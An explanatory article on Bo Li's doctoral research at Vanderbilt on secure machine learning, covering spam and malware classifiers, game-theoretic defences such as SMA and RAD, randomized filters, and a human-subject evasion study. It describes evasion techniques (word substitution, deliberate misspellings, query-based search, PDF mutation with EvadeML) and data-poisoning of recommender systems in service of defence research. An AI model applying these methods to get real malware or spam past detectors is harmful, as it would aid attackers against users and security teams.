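# Bo Li's doctoral research at Vanderbilt on machine learning against adversaries

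## The research problem and the game between learner and attacker

Bo Li is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning. As a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University from about 2013 to 2016, advised by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, she studied what happens to learning systems when someone deliberately manipulates their data. Her usual example is the spam filter. It is a classifier, a rule learned from labelled examples that sorts new inputs into classes, in this case malicious and benign. When spammers notice that their mail has stopped arriving, they rewrite it.

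Li's dissertation, *Secure learning in adversarial environments* (2016), describes three components: models of attacks based on the attacker's capabilities, goals and costs; an analysis of the defender and attackers as players in games; and practical algorithms that withstand many attackers at once. The applications include spam detection, malware detection and recommender systems, and the dissertation also covers the protection of private data.

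Li wrote most of the related papers with Vorobeychik. In 2014 they published *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, on filters that decide partly by chance, and *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, on spammers who swap one word for another. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* followed in 2015. In 2016 Li and Vorobeychik worked with Liyiming Ke on *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, in which human subjects played the spammer, and with Yining Wang and Aarti Singh on *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, about an attack on recommender systems through fake users. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) proposed a defence that works with any learning algorithm. *Evasion-Robust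 Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) combined that defence with an extended version of the 2014 work on word substitution.

The security company Symantec gave Li one of three graduate fellowships it awarded nationwide, along with an internship in San Jose, according to Vanderbilt University's *Computer science student receives Symantec Graduate Fellowship* (2015). Her work on industrial malware includes *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (2017), and the abstract of a talk she gave that year at the University of Central Florida mentions a malware detection system already in use. By then she was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan, and she later held posts at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and the University of Chicago.

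### Data that change because of the classifier

Ordinary classification assumes that future data will resemble the training data. For a spam filter, this means next month's mail should look much like the labelled mail it learned from. Spam breaks this assumption because it changes in response to the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for tracking gradual drift don't help much here, because they let the data change over time but don't let the change depend on the classifier.

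In their experiments, they trained a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as though words occurred independently, on messages from a linguistics mailing list and the spam sent to it. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages in their original form, and all 481 after a simulated spammer added up to twenty harmless words to each.

The usual remedy is to retrain the filter repeatedly. Li and Vorobeychik considered this weak because spammers adapt quickly and each round of training needs many newly labelled messages. If the labels are crowdsourced, an attacker can corrupt them too.

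In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts labels or inserts other false data before training, so that the system learns something wrong. Poisoning can be slow and hard to spot. Li and Vorobeychik describe "boiling frog" attacks on systems that retrain at intervals, in which each batch of contaminated data shifts the system's model of normal traffic too little to raise an alarm, but the shifts add up. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier alone and changes a malicious input until the classifier labels it benign, for instance by writing "m0ney" for "money". Most of Li's work on classifiers concerns evasion, and the work on recommender systems concerns poisoning.

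### The attacker's problem

A spammer can get past a filter by sending harmless text, such as a cake recipe, but that text won't sell the product. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) formulated this trade-off as the optimization problem that Li and Vorobeychik adopted.

Describe an email x by its features, where a feature is one measured property, such as whether the email contains a given word. Let x_A be the ideal instance, the email the spammer would send if there were no filter. The classifier g assigns +1 to malicious mail and −1 to benign mail. A cost function c measures how much the spammer loses by departing from x_A. The spammer then wants to

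minimize c(x′, x_A) over all emails x′ with g(x′) = −1.

Lowd and Meek used a weighted distance for the cost:

c(x′, x_A) = Σᵢ aᵢ · |x′ᵢ − x_A,ᵢ|

The weight aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the spammer. Removing the product's name presumably hurts a sales pitch more than removing another word, so the name gets a larger weight. If every weight is one and every feature records whether a word is present, the cost is the number of words added or removed.

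Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier completely, which Lowd and Meek thought unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can learn more only by sending test messages. They studied linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. They proved that when features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close as desired to the minimum cost with a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of filter weight to cost.

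The problem is harder when features record only whether a word is present or absent. Deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a spammer does not need to understand the whole filter. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with the message that passes and undoes, one at a time, any unnecessary differences from the ideal email. It then tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single different one, and stops when neither step helps. If all changes are weighted equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

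In practice the attack did better than that. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and attacked them with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, another linear model, and no disguise took more than 1.5 times the fewest changes possible. The search needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against the maximum entropy filter. Trying only the thousand most common words reduced these to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes to the message. These medians leave out the runs in which the search failed at its first step, 16.3% of them for naive Bayes and 27.6% for the other filter.

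A spammer can't send a quarter of a million test emails for free, so Li and Vorobeychik gave the attacker two limits. The query budget caps the number of tests. The cost budget caps how far an email can depart from the attacker's ideal before evasion is no longer worthwhile. If the best disguise the attacker has found exceeds this budget, the attacker sends the ideal email unchanged. Their 2018 paper drops the query limit and assumes, more pessimistically, that the attacker knows the classifier, including the numerical score behind each classification.

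The model requires the learner to know what spammers would ideally send. Li and Vorobeychik infer this from the training data by treating each malicious email as the ideal instance of a separate attacker. This assumption is convenient, but it is probably the weakest in the model. Spam collected from real inboxes has often already been altered to evade an earlier filter, so a "m0ney" in the training set may already be a disguise. Dalvi and colleagues needed a similar assumption and stated explicitly that the attacker had not tampered with the original training set. The distance cost also penalizes replacing a word with a synonym too heavily, which Li and Vorobeychik's substitution cost corrects.

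### Committing first

Dalvi and colleagues studied how a learner should choose a filter when the attacker reacts to it. In their game, each side moves once and knows the other's costs and payoffs. The attacker assumes that the filter is an ordinary naive Bayes model whose designer hasn't thought about attackers, and computes the lowest-cost disguise for each message. The learner then assumes this attack and computes the best reply. In the experiment with added words, the reply reduced the number of missed spam messages from 481 to 93, with no false alarms.

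That recovery depends on the attacker stopping there. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels instead of settling. Spammers overused certain harmless words until the filter treated them as suspicious, then dropped them until the filter treated them as harmless again.

The learner can avoid this chase by treating the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. The leader can work out the follower's best response to each possible commitment, then pick the commitment that gives the leader the best result after that response. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled spam filtering this way, with the learner as leader and an attacker who sees the finished filter and responds rationally. The review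 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the learner in this model has perfect information about the attacker's costs and possible actions.

Brückner and Scheffer allowed the attacker to have goals other than hurting the learner as much as possible. A fraudster wants profit, which isn't the exact opposite of what an email provider wants, so a defence against the worst case may be needlessly pessimistic. In exchange for this realism, they accepted other restrictions, merging all senders into one player, penalising changes by squared distance, and allowing features to take any real value.

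Their tests used real email, with older messages for training and later ones for testing. One version of their method won more statistical comparisons than it lost against each rival across four email collections combined. Its advantage was slight on a collection that spanned only a few months, which fits the idea that spammers need time to adapt. But email also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, and this kind of test can't separate those changes from spammers' adaptation.

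Li and Vorobeychik objected mainly to the real-valued features. An email either contains the word "money" or doesn't, and the best-performing malware detectors often use yes-or-no features too. In their own model, the learner still commits first, but there are many attackers, each with its own ideal instance, and features are either present or absent.

What the learner minimizes in their game is the adversarial risk, the training loss after every malicious example has given way to the attacker's best response. Let w be the classifier's parameters, f its score, and l the loss for a score when the true class is known. Let O(w, x) be the email that an attacker with ideal instance x sends in response to w. Then

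L_A(w) = Σ_benign l(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ_malicious l(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) + δ‖w‖

The last term penalizes complicated classifiers, as in ordinary training. Only O is new, and it makes the problem much harder because every change to w also changes the data on which the learner has to judge w.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 spam emails contain "money" and the other 10 contain "cash". Of 100 legitimate emails, 2 contain "money" and 15 others contain "cash". The learner can flag either word, both or neither, and each misjudged email counts as one error. Once spammers see the filter, they switch to whichever word it doesn't flag.

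| Words flagged | Errors on the original emails | Errors after spammers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| "cash" only | 105 | 115 |
| "money" only | 12 | 102 |
| Both | 17 | 17 |

Ordinary training flags only "money" because that makes 12 errors on the original emails, while flagging both "money" and "cash" makes 17. After the switch, all 100 spam emails say "cash" and get through, and the 2 false alarms remain. A learner that must commit first therefore flags both words, accepting 5 more errors on the original emails so that spammers can't evade the filter by switching from one word to the other.

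Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how spammers behave. If switching words exceeded their cost budget, they wouldn't switch, and flagging "money" alone would be the better choice. If only some of the 90 switched, the two filters would do equally well at 5 switchers, and flagging both words would be better at 6 or more. In the full problem, too, the learner has to know O. Li and Vorobeychik state this assumption and later test what happens when the learner's model of the attacker is wrong. Li and colleagues add that O needn't come from an optimization model and could instead reproduce the recorded behaviour of people trying to evade a filter. Both of Li's main defences for spam filters, the optimization method SMA and the retraining method RAD, aim to reduce adversarial risk.

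Poisoning reverses the order of moves. The attacker first plants false data, and the learner then trains on the result, so the attacker has to predict which data will lead the learner's training procedure to the desired mistake. Brückner and Scheffer thought it odd to let the attacker move first in spam filtering, because a spammer who discloses the coming changes before the learner picks a filter makes the learner's task simple. But a poisoner doesn't disclose which data are false, and Li's attack on recommender systems relies on making the fake users hard to tell from real ones.

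## Substitution attacks on spam filters, tested on simulated attackers

The distance cost counts replacing "money" with "cash" as two changes, one word removed and one added, although the sales pitch is as good as before. Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 paper is about feature cross-substitution, their term for achieving the same goal with a different feature. Spammers can use synonyms or misspellings, such as "claerance" for "clearance". Substitution isn't limited to email. A Unix user can display a file with "less", "more" or "cat", so a detector of malicious scripts that has learned only one of these commands is easy to evade.

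For each feature i, Li and Vorobeychik define an equivalence class Fᵢ, a set of features that an attacker can exchange for one another. Their equivalence-based cost is

c(x′, x_A) = Σᵢ min aᵢ · |x′ⱼ − x_A,ᵢ|, with the minimum over those j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed

Suppose all weights are one, the ideal email contains "money" but not "cash", and the disguised email contains "cash" but not "money". The distance cost is |0 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 2. The equivalence-based cost compares each word's old value with the new value of whichever changed word is closest. The old value of "money" and the new value of "cash" are both 1, and the old value of "cash" and the new value of "money" are both 0, so the swap costs 0. Three such swaps cost 6 under the distance cost, so a spammer with a cost budget of 5 gives up, but they cost 0 under the equivalence-based cost, so the same spammer gets through.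 Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs 1.

Letting attackers swap words within an equivalence class at zero cost may give them too much freedom. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that, with enough substitutions, even gullible readers would stop believing the email. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the equivalence classes and the cost budget should account for this. They left open how large the budget should be in practice, since nobody had measured how response rates depend on an email's wording. But the budget can't limit substitutions that have zero cost. If every misspelling is in the same class as the correct word, the model treats an email with every word misspelled as being as effective as the original.

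To simulate the attacker, Li and Vorobeychik extended Lowd and Meek's search so that it keeps a change when a substitute from the same class already makes up for it. On email from the Enron company, attackers who could swap letters had much lower costs under the new measure, and the gap grew with class size. When only one or two letters could change, the effect on the filter's errors was modest. It tended to be largest at a cost budget of 5, because under either cost function attacks mostly failed at very small budgets and succeeded at large ones.

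### Discarded words as substitutes

Designers of spam filters usually keep only the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, because a filter that uses too many words takes longer to train and can learn chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik argued that discarding words also helps spammers, who can replace a word that the filter flags with one that it ignores.

They ranked features by how much their frequencies differed between the two classes and kept the top n. For each n they trained naive Bayes, a neural network and two support vector machines (SVMs), one with a straight boundary and one with a curved boundary. An SVM is trained to separate the classes by the widest margin. A simulated attacker with unlimited queries then altered the malicious test items.

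| Data | Training and test items per fold | Class balance | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 and 2,000 | Half spam | 5 to 1,000 of 3,000 |
| Ling-spam, from a linguistics mailing list | 1,158 and 289 | Five legitimate emails per spam email | 5 to 500 of 1,000 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 and 119 | Four advertisements per other item | 5 to 200 of 200 |

For each classifier, they marked the smallest number of features that minimized the error. Attacks tended to raise this number with either cost function, which suggests that a learner who expects evasion should keep more words. Attacks also increased errors, and evasion could account for most of the errors when much of the traffic was malicious.

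One reviewer saw no shift in the best number of features in most of the plots. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the error curves are often nearly flat around the minimum, so they took the smallest number of features that reached it, and that they "do not claim universality". But on a flat curve, a tiny difference in error can move the minimum a long way, so the increase in errors is better evidence of the danger than the shift in the best number of features.

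Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which attackers needed fewer changes to evade a classifier with fewer features. A smaller dictionary may make a filter much easier to evade without making it less accurate on unaltered mail. In a linear classifier, this depends partly on how the weights are spread, because an attacker can evade the filter by changing only a few words if those words carry most of the weight.

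Zhang and colleagues propose choosing features that maximize G + λS, where G is the classifier's estimated performance without an attack, S is the average number of changes an attacker needs, and λ sets the balance between G and S. Their algorithm adds or removes one feature at a time. This is slow because every candidate requires training a new classifier and simulating the attacks again.

### Merging equivalent words

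Li and Vorobeychik's first defence, equivalence-based classification, trains the filter on equivalence classes, which are groups of words that an attacker can substitute for one another, instead of on individual words. Each class becomes one feature that records whether an email contains any word in the class, so swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change it. If the original features are word frequencies, the merged feature can be the sum of the frequencies in the class.

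On the Enron data, this simple method often did significantly better than Brückner and Scheffer's much more elaborate one. On Ling-spam it did relatively poorly, although even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error there, which left less to gain. Merging also loses information, because once "money" and "cash" share a feature, the filter can't treat them differently, even if one is common in legitimate mail. That might explain the Ling-spam result, but Li and Vorobeychik say only that the method's performance depends on the data. Their 2018 version proposes only SMA and RAD.

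### SMA: optimizing against the attacker's response

SMA, the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model, keeps the words separate and looks for the linear filter that does best after every attacker has responded. With malicious emails scoring above zero, it minimizes

α Σ_benign max(0, 1 + wᵀxᵢ) + (1 − α) Σ_malicious max(0, 1 − wᵀx̃ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here wᵀx is the weighted sum of an email's features, and x̃ᵢ is the email that attacker i sends in response to the weights w. The first two terms use the hinge loss, which is zero for an email on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least one and grows steadily otherwise. The parameter α balances false alarms against missed spam. The last term, the l1 penalty, selects features because it tends to set the weights of less useful words to zero. The second term counteracts this penalty whenever dropping a word would give attackers a useful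 substitute.

Because the responses x̃ᵢ change with w, Li and Vorobeychik express each attacker's problem as constraints in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. They start with a list of possible disguises. For each attacker and each disguise, a variable equals 1 if the attacker chooses that disguise and 0 otherwise, and each attacker's variables must add up to 1. Another variable indicates whether the filter passes the disguise.

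Further constraints require that an attacker's choice cost no more than any disguise that passes the filter. Adding a very large constant disables this comparison for disguises that the filter blocks. The program also enforces the cost budget.

With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible emails, so 30 features allow more than a billion. Li and Vorobeychik told the reviewers that the number of constraints grows in proportion to m · 2ⁿ, where m is the number of malicious emails. They said the full program could be solved only for toy problems.

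Li and Vorobeychik therefore shrink the program in two ways. First, they group the malicious emails into 100 clusters and treat the average of each cluster as one attacker's ideal email. Second, they start with a short list of random disguises, solve the program, and compute each attacker's response to the resulting filter. They add these responses to the list and solve again until the list stops changing. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters were enough for nearly optimal performance.

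Li and Vorobeychik compared SMA with an ordinary SVM and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's method. The attackers had a cost budget of 5 and could make 5 queries in one set of tests, and had a budget of 20 and could make 10 queries in the other. SMA did better than the alternatives on all three data sets, by a margin the researchers call dramatic. When they allowed the attacker more queries, SMA also kept more features, in line with their argument about discarded words.

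The comparison favours SMA, though, because the test attackers matched its assumptions, whereas Brückner and Scheffer's method is designed for attackers who can change features by any real amount. Five or ten queries is also far fewer than the thousands that Lowd and Meek's search needed against full-sized filters.

The 2018 version by Li and Vorobeychik adds a stronger competitor, an SVM with a penalty on its largest weight. The penalty suits attackers who prefer to change few words, because it keeps any single word from influencing the decision too much. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that matching the penalty to the attack can drastically improve a linear classifier's security. SMA still did significantly better than this SVM.

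SMA's worst limitation is the number of features it can handle. In 2014 Li and Vorobeychik wrote that their shortcuts let it handle "realistic problem instances", but two years later Li and colleagues wrote that it could handle only 10 to 30 features. The Enron experiments drew on a pool of 3,000 words, so a designer would have to discard at least 99% of them before running SMA. By Li and Vorobeychik's argument, discarding that many words leaves spammers with plenty of safe substitutes.

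### RAD: retraining until the attacks run out

Li and colleagues designed RAD to avoid this limit. It leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and adds simulated attacks to the training data, in a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the current data.
2. For each original malicious email, compute the attacker's response to that classifier.
3. Add every new response to the data, labelled as malicious.
4. Repeat until there are no new responses.

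In the example with "money" and "cash", the first round flags only "money". RAD adds the rewritten emails to the data, and the second round flags both words. Spammers can then no longer get through by switching words, so the loop ends at the best filter in the example, which makes 17 errors. Because a disguised spam email is still spam, this retraining needs no newly labelled mail.

Earlier researchers had also retrained classifiers on simulated attacks. Li and colleagues made the procedure systematic and proved a connection with adversarial risk. When the loop stops, the data already contain every attacker's response to the final classifier. Let w̄ be that classifier's weights and L_N(w̄) its loss on the enlarged training data, including the penalty. This total covers the legitimate emails, the attackers' responses to w̄, the original spam and the disguises from earlier rounds. Losses can't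 be negative, so leaving out the original spam and the superseded disguises can't increase the total. What remains is the adversarial risk of w̄, which can't be lower than the best any classifier achieves:

L_N(w̄) ≥ L_A(w̄) ≥ min L_A(w)

Li and colleagues present the result as an upper bound on the best possible adversarial risk. The first inequality matters more to someone who wants to use the filter, because it means the filter RAD produces has an adversarial risk no higher than its final training loss.

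The bound may be loose because after 20 rounds the data may contain 20 disguises of the same email, all of which count towards the training loss, while only the response to the final filter counts towards the adversarial risk. Li and colleagues could compare RAD with SMA only on a small problem, Enron with 30 features, where RAD did nearly as well and was much faster.

The bound also covers only the training emails, and it depends on the attack model. For many attack models, finding the attacker's best disguise is NP-hard. If RAD trains on approximate solutions, the bound may not hold, because a real attacker may find a better disguise.

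Li and colleagues approximated the attack by changing one randomly chosen feature at a time to make the message look more benign while keeping the penalty for altering it low. They repeated the search from several random starting points. They also proved a weaker bound that holds with a chosen probability and allows for the chance that the search misses the best disguise. In their experiments, that chance fell quickly as they added starting points.

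RAD handled 2,000 word features on Enron and 784 pixels per image in a collection of handwritten digits. When the loop ran until it stopped on its own, it took between 5 and 20 rounds. Li and colleagues tested RAD with logistic regression (another linear classifier), an SVM and a neural network. Without retraining, all three became much less accurate when the attacker faced only a small penalty for making changes. The size of that penalty hardly affected their accuracy after retraining. On unaltered data, retraining never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it.

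Most of these tests used the same kind of attacker in training and testing. In others, Li and colleagues deliberately gave RAD the wrong cost function. For example, one test attacker could substitute equivalent words, while RAD had trained on a cost function that ignored equivalence. They found RAD was robust to such mistakes, though the attackers in these tests were still optimizing a formula.

Li and colleagues also tested filters on emails that people had rewritten. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik had recorded how human subjects changed ten spam and phishing emails to get past an SVM filter, and had built a statistical model of that behaviour. A filter retrained against this model caught more of the subjects' rewritten emails than the ordinary SVM did. The subjects were also much less effective than the simulated attackers, so Li and colleagues thought the danger in many settings is probably smaller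 than tests with optimized attacks suggest.

### Attacks on features and attacks on files

A simulated attacker edits a list of features, but a real one has to produce a working email or file. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether training a classifier against simulated attackers protects it against real ones. They studied PDF malware, for which other researchers had already developed attacks that alter the files themselves.

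Their main attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF, then runs each variant in an isolated environment to see whether it still behaves maliciously. It keeps altering promising variants until the detector accepts one that is still malicious or the attack reaches its limit of 20 generations. Tong and colleagues ran it on 100 malicious files against four detectors: SL2013 and Hidost, which examine a document's structure, and two versions of PDFRate, which examines its content and metadata. One version of PDFRate used numerical features and the other used yes-or-no features. The researchers retrained the detectors with the same kind of loop as RAD, using either feature-level attacks or EvadeML itself. The table gives the share of files for which EvadeML failed.

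| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature-level attacks | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Feature-level training helped every detector that needed it, but many files could still get past the two structural detectors. Several of the retrained detectors also missed noticeably more unaltered malware when set to give very few false alarms.

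Hidost, a revision of SL2013 meant to make evasion harder, also offers an indirect test of merging. It combines structural features with the same or similar meanings, much as equivalence-based classification combines words. EvadeML succeeded against Hidost more often than against SL2013. But Hidost has 961 features to SL2013's 6,087, so the comparison can't separate the effect of merging from that of having fewer features.

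Tong and colleagues traced the weakness of feature-level training to changes that no working attack could make. They identified eight conserved features in SL2013 and seven in Hidost, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. Repeating the training with these features held fixed raised the share of failed attacks from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The distance penalty therefore overstates the difficulty of substitutions that are nearly effortless and understates that of changes that are impossible.

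Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose benign features to add to malware. The detectors trained on real EvadeML attacks had resisted EvadeML, but in most cases they stopped none of the MalGAN attacks. Those retrained at the feature level with conserved features held fixed stopped all of them. In this test, training on a rough model of many possible attacks protected better against an unfamiliar attack than training on exact copies of one attack.

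In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2020), Chen, Wang and colleagues later built a classifier that forced attackers to change up to ten times as many features as ordinary classifiers did. Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments could serve as conserved features for spam, but they tested only PDF files.

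## Randomized filters: theorems and an experiment with people

SMA and RAD produce fixed filters, which always give the same email the same verdict. An attacker who sees enough verdicts may be able to work out the filter's rule. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied how easy this is and whether a filter that decides partly by chance is harder to beat.

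### Copying a filter from its verdicts

They first proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently copy it from its outputs. "Efficiently" means computing time and the number of examples grow only polynomially as the permitted error and the chance of failure shrink.

The proof is short. Suppose the defender picks a filter from some family, such as the linear classifiers, using an algorithm that gets close to the family's best member on any data. The attacker collects ordinary emails, labels each one with the filter's verdict, and runs the same algorithm on them. The filter itself belongs to the family and makes no errors on these labels, so the algorithm must return a classifier that almost always agrees with it, even where the filter is wrong.

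The theorem guarantees only a copy that is accurate on average over ordinary mail, so it doesn't contradict Lowd and Meek's result that deciding whether a single word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. A copy that gives the same verdict as the filter on 99% of emails can still be wrong about every email containing "m0ney", if fewer than 1% of emails contain it. A spammer's disguised email is likely to have rare features like this, so an accurate copy doesn't guarantee that the disguise will work. The attacker also needs the filter's verdicts on a representative sample of mail.

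In tests on the Enron data, copying worked much better against an SVM than against naive Bayes. Vorobeychik and Li attribute this to the SVM being the more effective algorithm, which helps the attacker as much as the defender.

Randomization makes the attacker's copy of the filter imperfect. Suppose the filter picks a classifier at random for each email, h₁ with probability p and h₂ otherwise, and the two disagree on a share D of emails. The attacker's best copy imitates the classifier the filter uses more often. It is wrong when the filter uses the other one and the two disagree, so its error is D · min(p, 1 − p), which peaks at D/2 when p = 1/2.

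Choosing at random between accurate classifiers can cause little such confusion, because two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂ can disagree on at most e₁ + e₂ of emails. Vorobeychik and Li saw this in the Enron data when they trained two filters on separate halves of the features and chose between them at random. This made copying harder when the filters were trained on few emails, but the advantage faded with more training data, as the two filters grew more alike.

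### How often to use each classifier

Let h₂ be the better classifier, so that e₁ ≥ e₂. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one input that is sure to fool a chosen classifier. If the filter happens to use the other one, Vorobeychik and Li assume that the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − D, the chance that the two agree. An attack on h₁ then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − D) = 1 − D(1 − p)

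and an attack on h₂ with probability 1 − Dp. The attacker goes for whichever classifier the filter uses more often, so the defender does best with a 50/50 mix, which holds the attacker's success to 1 − D/2. If D is 0.12, this is 0.94, compared with 1 for a fixed filter. The classifiers' ordinary errors don't affect the choice of p, because the attacker always finds an input that fools the chosen classifier.

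More accurate classifiers do worse against targeted attacks. With errors of 0.10 and 0.05, D can be as high as 0.15, which would lower the attacker's success to 0.925. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the attacker's success can't fall below 0.985. Vorobeychik and Li took the result as a sign that a defender shouldn't consider targeted attacks alone, not as a reason to use bad classifiers.

The result also depends on treating the attacker's chosen email as if it were a random one. Vorobeychik and Li write that this simplification doesn't affect their analysis, but it can change the numbers a lot. If the error rates of h₁ and h₂ are 0.10 and 0.05 and D is 0.12, both classifiers are wrong on only 1.5% of emails. An attacker who picks at random among h₁'s mistakes would fool h₂ 15% of the time, compared with 88% in the model, and one who picks among h₂'s mistakes would fool h₁ 30% of the time. A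 50/50 mix would then limit the attacker to 65%, and the limit would depend on how much the classifiers' mistakes overlap. But an attacker who knows enough to find an email that fools both classifiers succeeds every time, whatever the mix.

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad class of inputs without picking a particular one. In the simplest version, the attack affects a share f of inputs and the filter gets all of those wrong. Its total error is

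f + (1 − f)(p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂)

Randomizing can't prevent errors on the affected inputs, and on the rest it only raises the error by sometimes using the worse classifier. With e₁ = 0.10, e₂ = 0.05 and f = 0.30, the error is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335 if the filter always uses h₂, and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.075 = 0.3525 with a 50/50 mix.

The exception is when the better classifier is also easier to attack. If the attacker targets the classifier that best fits the observed verdicts, a 50/50 mix can divert the attack to the one that is harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li thought the two would usually be about equally vulnerable, so the exception would seldom matter. But in the same example, a small difference is enough. If an attack on h₁ affects 30% of inputs, mixing is better once an attack on h₂ affects 32%. The exception disappears if the attacker chooses the target that causes the most errors,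 because the choice no longer depends on p.

In a more general version, the attacker can partly single out the inputs that the filter classifies correctly. Randomizing is then worthwhile in more cases, and the best mix sometimes uses one classifier more often than the other. Vorobeychik and Li still expected that using the better classifier alone would usually be best, though their argument for this version relied partly on plausibility. They considered spam mostly indiscriminate and spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to a particular victim, more targeted.

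### A separate decision for each input

Mixing two given classifiers is a narrow kind of randomization. The method that Li and Vorobeychik proposed in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) uses learning only to infer what attackers want. A separate step then chooses a randomized policy that accounts for evasion and respects operational constraints, such as a limit on how many alerts a security team can investigate.

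Choosing the policy is a linear program, but it is too large to solve directly because yes-or-no features allow so many inputs. Li and Vorobeychik therefore write the policy as a weighted sum of a small number of parity functions. A parity function depends only on whether an even or odd number of features in a chosen set are present. Enough of these functions can express any rule on yes-or-no features, so the method saves computation by finding a few that nearly suffice. They also start with only some of the program's constraints and add more after each computed attack, much as SMA builds up its list of disguises.

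### People against a noisy filter

The attackers above are all mathematical models. To see how people evade filters, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each subject did at most two tasks, for a total of 482. In each task, the subject rewrote one of ten spam or phishing emails up to 20 times, trying to get it past a filter while staying close to the original. Subjects couldn't see the filter or the scoring rule, but after each submission they learned whether it had passed and, if so, its score. They earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

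The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words and was about 91% accurate on ordinary test mail. In one arm of the experiment, it flipped each verdict with 10% probability. Ke and colleagues also varied the scoring at random, using either the distance cost or the equivalence-based cost, which doesn't penalize synonyms or small misspellings. They rescaled the scores within each task to run from 10 to 100.

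| Average score | Distance cost | Equivalence-based cost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 24.02 | 30.06 | 26.87 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 19.98 | 20.58 | 20.29 |

The filter blocked 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it, but this difference understates the effect on the subjects. Flipping a tenth of the verdicts would by itself have lowered the blocked share from 77% to about 72%, since most of the verdicts were blocks. For the share to reach 82%, the filter must have judged about 90% of the noisy group's emails to be spam before any flips, which means the people facing noise wrote much worse disguises.

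It also follows that most flips let a bad disguise through, so noise mainly gave people false encouragement. This fits Ke and colleagues' regression on the noisy group, where the odds that the next email would fail rose more than twentyfold if the previous verdict had been a flip, and every earlier flip multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The gap between the two groups widened as they gained experience. Emails that got through scored about the same in both groups, so noise made passing harder without making the successful disguises worse.

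Subjects without noise also made slightly more edits per submission, nearly 48 compared with about 46. Substitutions made up 52% of their edits, compared with 47% in the noisy group. That may be why the equivalence-based cost raised scores by 25% without noise and by a statistically insignificant 3% with it. In both groups, people spent more time on their next attempt after their score improved and less after repeated failures.

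Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of all edits, and changes of one or two characters for over 45%. Some of these small changes were accidental, because many short words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced something that isn't in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. A filter designer who groups equivalent words should probably address misspellings like "m0ney" before synonyms like "cash".

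Emails were harder to disguise when the filter used a larger share of their words as features. In the regression, raising that share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds that an attempt failed. This agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's simulations, in which discarding words helped attackers. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on noise, because there were only ten emails and they differed in other ways that may have made some easier to disguise.

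Ke and colleagues also built a model of the subjects' behaviour, which Li later used to retrain filters with RAD. For each word the filter used, an SVM predicted whether the person would change it, based on the last two submissions, the feedback and the person's demographics. Another set of SVMs predicted whether a deleted word would get a substitute. The predictions were over 97% accurate in cross-validation, although high accuracy is easy to reach if most words stay the same between attempts.

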